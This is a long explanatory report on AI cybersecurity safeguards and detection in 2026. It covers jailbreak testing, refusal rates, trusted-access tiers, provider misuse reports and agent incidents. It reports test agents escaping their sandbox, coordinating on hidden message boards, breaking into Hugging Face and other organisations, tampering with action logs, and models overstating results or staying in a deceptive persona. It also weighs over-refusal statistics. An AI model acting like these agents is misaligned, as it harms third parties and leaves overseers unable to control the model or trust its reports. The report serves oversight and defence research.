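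The searches for new jailbreaks come closer to testing how the safeguards handle unknown attacks. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without a redesign, probably exist for any model of this type. It aims to make finding them require a lot of resources. One part of its own search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours (almost 23 years) on a single A100, an older AI chip, not counting the computing power that the attacking models used. OpenAI's searchers also had information that outsiders lack, so an ordinary criminal would probably need more effort to find the same weaknesses.

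OpenAI's search found new jailbreaks, while the four outside companies found none that met the criteria set for their results. These findings are compatible because the companies' result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria. OpenAI ranks jailbreaks first by how much forbidden behaviour they make possible, and then by how much they reduce the model's ability. This ranking is sensible because a jailbreak that gets Astra to comply but impairs its ability is less dangerous than one that leaves its ability intact.

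In SecureBio's test, Astra refused more of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused only 66.2% of them. But Astra also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. Where harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, as they do in security work, an increase of that size would affect far more honest users than criminals. OpenAI's own biology tests show a milder version of the same pattern, with safe answers to the most severe requests rising from 94.3% to 99.8% and unnecessary refusals doubling from 1.1% to 2.2%.

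### When GPT-6.2 refused less

OpenAI responded to the weaker jailbreak resistance of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by moving the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. It also tightened the default limits on security work because the models were so capable. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes that these limits hinder some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for security tasks that OpenAI permits.

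Lowering the model's threshold for refusal makes it refuse more attackers and more defenders, but doesn't make it better at telling them apart. This is a reasonable emergency measure for a model that is about to be released. A lasting fix would need training that makes the model harder to mislead without making it refuse more legitimate requests.

Outside testers found a similar weakness in biology before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant, tested with its classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Earlier test versions, including one of GPT-6 Astra, had behaved differently. SecureBio received access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the updated variant refused every request in that test. The public release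 followed on 17 November.

Every version with the full production safeguards had refused those requests, so customers would probably not have benefited from the weakness even if nobody had noticed it. This is a good reason to have several layers of safeguards and to test each one separately, since a test of the finished product alone would have missed the fault. The perfect score after the repair is less informative, because it comes from the same test that had revealed the problem. The repair may have fixed the weakness in general or only for the requests in that test.

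A good result for one model may also not apply to the next. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most robust frontier model in September, but within eleven weeks Astra had a less robust successor. A governance team that approved Astra because of its jailbreak scores would have had no basis for extending that approval to the successor.

### Who gets the blocked capabilities

Under trusted access, the provider makes part of the decision about ambiguous requests before unlocking anything, when it can ask who the customer is and what work they do.

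*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak scheme, both open to approved individuals and organisations that do authorised security work. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, gives access to general-purpose models without the system-level blocks on security requests. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has specially trained for security research and that refuse less. Applicants must verify their identity, accept limits on use and make legal declarations about their work.

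For some tasks, Astra completes many more requests with Blue access than with ordinary access. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw, with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which defenders imitate an attack on their own systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Completion also rose to 100% for finding, analysing and repairing flaws. If the accounting firm had been a Daybreak customer, Astra could have produced the demonstration for the sceptical manager.

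These figures also indicate which layer does the blocking. Astra completes most demonstrations once OpenAI lifts the system-level blocks, so the classifiers must be stopping nearly all of those requests in ordinary use, with little help from the model's own refusals. But Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests for more advanced attacks, even with Blue access. In an August test, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95% of such requests, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue. Trained refusals matter most for these requests, so a decline in jailbreak resistance is serious for a model with Astra's skills.

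OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users and still blocks the highest-risk kinds of help. But vetting doesn't prove that a customer has permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised and to enforce those limits with permission settings. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's introduction to the specialised model it launched on 5 November, says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This protects honest researchers from an agent that does more than they intended, but a dishonest researcher can still set a scope that includes someone else's network.

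Access to the strongest cyber capabilities has narrowed. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went to only a small number of approved customers at first, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI planned to offer reduced security refusals in GPT-6.2 only to customers with separate approval for Daybreak Red, according to a passage of the system card on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. A defender with Blue access to an earlier model therefore could not assume that GPT-6.2 would be as permissive.

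Anthropic was more selective from the start, releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to a small set of organisations through Project Glasswing. It has continued to restrict later Mythos models to approved partners and sells Fable to everyone else, so the split between models partly serves the same purpose as OpenAI's tiers. Google runs its own trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program, alongside Gemini 4 Argon. A small group of partners is easier to vet and supervise than a large pool of applicants, but restricting access this way leaves out more of the people who maintain vulnerable systems.

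### Defenders who remain blocked

Security teams were complaining about refusals before Astra came out. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many faced high refusal rates from frontier models across the industry. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, even though its users had passed vetting.

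Over-blocking also harms security. If the programmer can't demonstrate the flaw, the manager may postpone the repair, and an attacker who finds it in the meantime can exploit it without the provider's permission. In OpenAI's announcement, Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of occasional effort. A customer quoted by OpenAI is not a neutral source, but his example suggests what a defender without access might lose.

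The 2.4% completion rate is the closest the Astra card comes to measuring how much the safeguards hinder legitimate cybersecurity work. It suggests that Astra will refuse ordinary users almost every time they ask for a proof of concept. But OpenAI chose these tasks to represent useful defensive work rather than sampling them from customer requests, so the figure doesn't measure the share of all legitimate security requests that Astra blocks. Many firms mainly need to find and repair flaws, which is less likely to require a working attack.

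Blocks can also affect people who aren't doing security work. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt long-running tasks or tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the API stops. If a company has built an automated service on the API, a false alarm can leave work unfinished until someone notices.

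According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants and acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. It plans to start with strict limits and relax them as its safeguards become more precise and its checks on customers improve. This order is defensible because OpenAI can correct excessive caution later but can't undo an attack. The stricter defaults for GPT-6.2 show that the limits may not loosen steadily.

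### Unequal access

A large bank can pass vetting more easily than a small accounting firm because it has a security department, lawyers who can make the required declarations and a direct relationship with the provider. JPMorgan Chase already uses OpenAI's security models through Amazon's Bedrock to test its own systems, according to ETV Bharat's *సైబర్ భద్రతకు OpenAI కొత్త అస్త్రం* (2026). The accounting firm may run equally vulnerable software but have no one on staff who would think to apply.

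OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations, and is expanding the scheme in phases. In December it also offered up to $25 million in Amazon cloud credits for security work in essential services. At $50,000 for each eligible customer, that would cover 500 customers. The credits expire at the end of March 2027, so customers have less than four months to use them. The credits reduce the price of the models, but customers still need approval and enough skilled staff to act on what the models find.

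OpenAI is also taking steps to restrict access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk, which creates another inequality. The restrictions make it harder for hostile groups to apply through a local company, but a hospital there may depend on the same software as hospitals elsewhere, and its patients are no less exposed when that software has a flaw.

Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that the restrictions are too loose. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* points out that OpenAI limited its most capable security model to vetted teams, then sold models with similar abilities to the public about two weeks later. It concludes that banks must assume attackers now have the same tools as the banks' own defenders.

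That conclusion assumes that any customer can get a model to do everything it is capable of. Ordinary customers of GPT-6.2 face refusals and classifiers that approved users of GPT-6 Cyber largely avoid, and OpenAI made those refusals stricter before the release. But PYMNTS is right that the separation now depends heavily on safeguards working. Outsiders have to steal access to a model that OpenAI withholds from the public, whereas they can open an account to use a similar model that it sells with safeguards, and then look for ways around those safeguards.

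### Stolen and shared credentials

Vetting only helps if the person who passed it is the one using the account. Daybreak accounts are especially attractive to thieves because they have fewer blocks. OpenAI's threat model includes stolen trusted identities and approved users who go beyond their permitted work.

From 1 September, OpenAI required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key, a small device needed in addition to a password. According to the Astra card, individual members who don't turn on the company's Advanced Account Security receive only standard access. These measures should stop most thieves who have only a password, but they do little to stop an approved employee from misusing the account or letting a colleague use it.

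Continued monitoring is the main protection against misuse by people already inside the scheme, but misuse is harder to detect there than elsewhere. Approved penetration testers send requests that look like attacks all day, so a thief who takes over one of their accounts may hardly change the account's usual traffic. The provider can look for other changes, such as an unfamiliar location or a sudden increase in volume. The tester's employer has better information, because it knows which systems its staff were supposed to attack that week. OpenAI recommends that security teams add their own monitoring and human oversight to higher-risk work, which leaves the customer responsible for a check that the provider is poorly placed to make.

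## Cases of misuse that providers have detected

Providers also publish reports about customers they have caught misusing their models. These reports offer less controlled evidence than tests, but they describe real people using released products, most of whom were trying not to attract attention. Some also describe the evidence that led the provider to the user and what the provider never found out.

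### Two campaigns from 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money by threatening to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into them and analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand. The criminal typically demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

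The criminal told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. By the last stage of each attack, the record contained clear evidence of the user's real purpose, because a security tester has no use for a ransom note. Anthropic doesn't say what drew its attention or when the campaign began. After banning the accounts, it started to build a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method, so that its standard enforcement would catch similar behaviour. This suggests that the standard system had not been catching such behaviour reliably.

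Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

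Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, looking for a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. At its busiest, the group's system performed several operations a second. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work. This hindered the attackers, but it also means investigators can't rely on the model's account of what an attack achieved.

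According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Each task could pass as legitimate alone, so the signal came from the amount and persistence of the activity. An agent that attacks many targets for hours leaves far more evidence of this kind than a person who asks a chatbot for advice. The evidence consists of requests and tool calls, so a provider has it even when its model writes little reasoning.

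Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations. It could see only what the group did with Claude. The group's own software kept track of the campaign between sessions, and there were signs that it later passed its access to other teams. Anthropic doesn't give the date of the first malicious request, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

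The kinds of help GTG-1002 asked for would not have singled it out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse from 0 to 100 for risk. GTG-1002 scored 100 but used only 30 attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The group was dangerous because its software linked the techniques into a campaign that ran largely by itself. A monitor that only counts suspicious techniques would miss that difference.

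### The reports from 2026

Anthropic published its next large collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on 10 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, scams, propaganda, surveillance and work on weapons. Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

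OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mostly covers scams and covert influence campaigns. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), these involved both ChatGPT and API access, and OpenAI banned the accounts. OpenAI's announcement of the report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), says that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. OpenAI had reported the same tendency in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published the previous October.

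Google can also look at attacks from the victim's side, through Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's work as well as on Gemini. An investigator at a victim's company may find signs of AI use whichever model the attacker chose, and according to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page, one edition of the tracker covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini. In February, the group had reported that attackers were using AI to work more productively in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, it described a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

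The table gives the same facts for six of Anthropic's cases, the first two from 2025 and the rest from the September 2026 report. That report says its misuse cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but usually doesn't specify which one each user used.

| Case | What the user sought | Model | Signal, and who noticed | How long it had run | What Anthropic did | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
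| Data extortion | Ransom payments for stolen data | Claude Code, version undisclosed | Undisclosed | At least 17 organisations in a month; start undisclosed | Banned accounts; began a new classifier | The exact number of victims |
| GTG-1002 | Intelligence from about 30 targets | Claude Code, version undisclosed | Sustained activity, noticed by Anthropic | Undisclosed | Banned accounts; notified victims and authorities | Anything done without Claude |
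| French-speaking hacktivist | Data about European political parties and their supporters | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Undisclosed | About a month, on customers' stolen API keys | Disrupted the activity; shared intelligence | The exact amount stolen, estimated at 12 to 26 GB |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Pro-Russian news that seemed local | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project | A daily operation; start undisclosed | Removed the account; built new detections | What happened to the material after it left Claude |
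| Virology platform | Help with research on altering a virus | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | A biology classifier blocked a request; Anthropic's staff followed it up | Undisclosed | Banned accounts; informed other AI companies and governments | Content under zero data retention |
| Dating apps | Money from users who believed they were talking to people | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Undisclosed | At least two weeks | Banned accounts; informed other AI companies and app stores | The deception, from inside any one conversation |

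Anthropic doesn't disclose the signal in three of these cases. It has a good reason, since criminals also read the reports, but the omissions make it hard to tell which kinds of evidence matter most. In the September report, Anthropic is more open about who started each investigation into influence campaigns. Of the nine investigations described, seven began inside Anthropic and two began with outside tips. One tip was about the Central African radio operation. The other came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its service. That tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in Kenya.

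### The virology platform

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that affect how well the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. Such research could help with vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

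The request led Anthropic to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic couldn't read much of what they did, because the platform used a service with zero data retention. One blocked request exposed this large operation, but only because a person then considered where the research would take place, which the application stated. If the applicants had left that out, the block might have looked like another refusal to an ordinary virologist.

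Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Some sensitive requests went to other companies' models instead. Anthropic stresses that the people in its biology cases are working scientists and does not claim they intended harm. Even after a full investigation, it could establish that they had broken its access rules but could not determine what they ultimately wanted to do with the research.

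In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

### When the reasoning mentioned the harm

In a case that bears directly on written reasoning, a studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps, where users paid to keep talking. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

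No single conversation revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app. But in a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway. A monitor that read the reasoning could have flagged these conversations, even though the messages alone showed little wrong.

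Misuse teams could lose this kind of evidence when models write less. But this is only one case, and the remarks were rare. Anthropic doesn't say whether the remarks helped it find the studio or whether it found them only when examining accounts it already suspected. The company says its broader checks for account abuse, which don't depend on the model's reasoning, often stop accounts from the reseller networks the studio used.

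### What a ban leaves in place

A provider can usually see an operation only while the user keeps asking for help. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic learned of one field test because it apparently failed and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. If the test had succeeded, Anthropic might never have known about it. By the time the company banned the accounts, the group had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

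In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the platform, because it runs on local computers with local models. In both cases the provider acted on the harmful use it found, but the users kept what they had already made. When a provider detects misuse therefore matters as much as whether it does, and the reports rarely give enough dates to judge whether a provider acted in time.

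### Networks built to copy a model

The September report also accuses seven Chinese AI companies of covertly copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. Distillation is a normal technique when the owner of the original model agrees, but Anthropic says these companies did it without permission and on a huge scale, through networks of fraudulent accounts. The table gives figures for the five companies whose exchanges Anthropic counted.

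| Company accused | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Undisclosed |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

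These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and the accused companies are its competitors. But if the figures are roughly right, a provider can link thousands of accounts to one organisation. Anthropic says it links accounts using their metadata and signs of irregular activity, and that it tries to identify the organisation behind a network instead of banning its accounts one at a time.

Anthropic must have connected Moonshot's accounts by something other than their volume of requests. In the ten days for which Anthropic counted these accounts, they sent almost 300,000 requests, or about 56 each. That is fewer than six a day, which is normal for an honest customer. By contrast, at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 850, which is a lot for one person.

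Providers can link accounts more easily in these cases than in most cyberattacks. A company that wants training data needs millions of answers, and each request adds to the pattern that reveals the operation. An intruder may need only a few hundred requests, fewer than one of Alibaba's accounts sent on its busiest day. The figures therefore show that linking works against large operations with a common purpose, but they provide little evidence about whether it works against someone who spreads a single break-in over a few accounts.

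Finding a network also didn't always stop it. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies used the same resellers. An investigator who assumed linked accounts belonged to one customer would have blamed the wrong company for some of the traffic.

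According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One person, whom Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, asked what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of an individual. The account details would have led an investigator to a fictitious customer. The request itself was far more revealing, but its sender did not know that Anthropic would receive it.

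Copying also affects how much written reasoning outsiders can study. Several of the networks sought Claude's reasoning in particular because it is valuable for training. One of Anthropic's responses was to have Claude summarise its reasoning before it answers. This makes the transcripts less useful both to copiers and to outsiders who want to test monitors. Anthropic argues that copying is also a safety risk, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

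### More cases, or better detection

Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. A case had to be detected before anyone could choose to publish it, so the reports establish that monitoring finds some misuse but can't show what share it misses. The number of cases in a report is also a poor guide to trends:

detected cases = actual cases × share detected

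If a provider detects 200 malicious accounts one year and 400 the next, misuse may have doubled while the detection rate stayed the same. Misuse may also have stayed the same, at 1,000 accounts, while the detection rate rose from 20% to 40%. Or monitoring may have gotten much worse, with the detection rate falling from 20% to 10% as the number of malicious accounts grew from 1,000 to 4,000.

The most systematic figures come from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

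Better detection could in principle explain the whole increase. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk accounts in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches 20% of the low-risk accounts (200) and 10% of the higher-risk accounts (100), so a third of the detected accounts are higher-risk. It then improves its monitoring of serious attacks. In the second half, it still catches 200 low-risk accounts but now catches 25% of the higher-risk accounts (250). The higher-risk share of detected accounts rises to 56%, although the users haven't changed.

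Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to identify the attack techniques, which probably left out many users whom Anthropic stopped after a few requests. The risk score also depends partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change to the classifiers could change the scores.

There is some evidence of a real shift. In the second half of the period, users of the banned accounts asked for more help with work inside networks they had already entered, and less with writing malicious software in advance. Google's investigators, who can start from the victim's side, also reported that attackers were using AI more. Such investigations begin only when a victim notices a break-in, so they too have a selection bias, but a different one from Anthropic's. It seems likely that misuse has grown, but how much is unknown.

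A provider could use outside tips to estimate roughly how much misuse it misses. If victims, journalists and other companies reported 50 malicious accounts in a year and the provider had already flagged 35 of them, that would suggest it catches about 70% of such accounts. The true figure would probably be lower, because outsiders and monitors tend to notice the same conspicuous cases. Anthropic's report mentions two tips that led to new cases of influence campaigns, but it doesn't give the number of tips about accounts Anthropic had already caught, so readers can't calculate this percentage from its published figures.

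### Whether detection is getting slower

To find out whether newer models make misuse harder to detect, a provider would need to record the time from a user's first harmful request to the first flag, and compare it across models for similar kinds of misuse. No provider appears to publish these times. The reports give a few durations, but they measure different things, and none is the time to detection. Anthropic gives a month's worth of victims for the extortion campaign, a month of activity for the hacktivist, and about three weeks for one stolen key that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used.

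Even a published series of detection times could make misuse of the newest model look quicker to detect than it is. Imagine that a provider detects half of all cases after one month and the other half after two years. A report on a model's first year would include only the quick detections, so the average detection time would be one month. The slow cases would appear later, when the provider was probably already selling a different model.

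This problem affects a striking finding in the September report, that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Fable was on sale for less than three months of the reporting period, and only approved partners could use Mythos. A slow, careful attacker who started with Fable in July might not have been caught by the end of August.

Stronger safeguards may explain part of the finding. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because the safeguards degraded its results, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu did all the work with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers on the stronger ones block such requests. Some people still seek the best models for misuse. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty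 AI companies in about four days in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model, though Anthropic says every attempt failed.

Anthropic attributes its own difficulties to requests that could also be legitimate, a problem that has little to do with written reasoning. It found a Russian buyer of military and civilian goods hard to identify because each request for a quote or a supplier looked ordinary. In two cases involving toxins, the classifiers let most of the work through by design, since the same research could lead to painkillers or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably determine intent in such fields, and that the safest way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

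## Incidents that were noticed late

Reports about customer misuse rarely say how long a provider took to notice it. Several accidents in 2026 are better documented. In each, AI agents reached real computer systems without permission, and in most cases the organisation running them later published a timeline. These incidents show what organisations learned from monitors and logs when they were watching their own agents and needed no customer's consent to read the records. They don't measure how well providers detect misuse, because no customer was trying to do harm.

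### How long each incident took to notice

| Incident (2026) | When it happened | Who noticed | When the organisation running the agents knew | When it was disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (dates unconfirmed) | 18 June | Not established | August | Government told on 10 September |
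| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic, while reviewing old test records | By 24 July | Victims told on 27 July; public told on 30 July |
| AISI's cyber test | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security team | 28 July | 4 August |

AISI noticed its incident within about three days. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's security monitoring then flagged unusual data leaving a test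 system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest breach. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found all three breaches by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were affected, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed either. Relying on victims to report break-ins would therefore have revealed at most one of the three.

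If the Medicare dates are right, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of that incident and at least another ten days to tell the Australian government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026) contains the fullest timeline. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which gives agents flaws in real software and asks them to write working attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off its misuse classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

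In May, during training, agents started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using these notes and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any action in response.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' traffic knocked the service offline.

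OpenAI then rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access again and a new message board.

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

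Another alert on 19 July, this time about activity in OpenAI's own systems, led investigators to a cache of Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Without that conversation, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect the two incidents.

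OpenAI responded much faster to this alert than to the one in June, but responders still took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test runs. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### What the agents' reasoning revealed

OpenAI also brought in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main message board in about five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

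The agents did little to hide their intentions in their reasoning. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the others. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help their peers. A few objected. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, describes one that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

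The reasoning also helped explain the attack. OpenAI's report describes agents looking for the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how it was scored. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. An investigator with only Hugging Face's server logs could have traced the break-in but would have had little chance of discovering this motive.

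Many agents were attempting impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have treated an agent's continued work on one of these tasks as a simple warning sign that the agent needed a closer look.

The agents' records of their actions were less trustworthy than their reasoning. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of these records. The investigators found only small experiments, but couldn't rule out having missed subtler alterations. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different records. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they couldn't address the difference.

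The agents showed no similar interest in changing their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on models' reasoning. If so, that policy preserved the evidence that made the investigation possible.

### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

Wijk and colleagues can't say whether OpenAI should have acted earlier. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. A commenter on LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Almost all the evidence about the warnings OpenAI missed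 therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although the company does disclose several facts that embarrass it.

#### No monitor running

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had focused them on its employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs like this one. AISI had no monitor designed to watch its test in progress. Its general security monitoring detected the behaviour, and AISI concedes that a dedicated monitor could have flagged or blocked it sooner. Anthropic had evidence of the breaches in its records from April onwards, but found them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

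This explains the longest delay in the table, apart perhaps from the Medicare case, but it isn't evidence of whether newer models are harder to observe. Anthropic had left the records unexamined for months, and a review of them found all three breaches within about a day. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

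#### Alerts that didn't stop the work

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the responders who investigated it found the message board. They did not end the test, and it is unclear from the published account whether they lacked the authority to or saw no need. OpenAI has since promised to define more clearly who can pause or end such work, which suggests that the authority was at least unclear.

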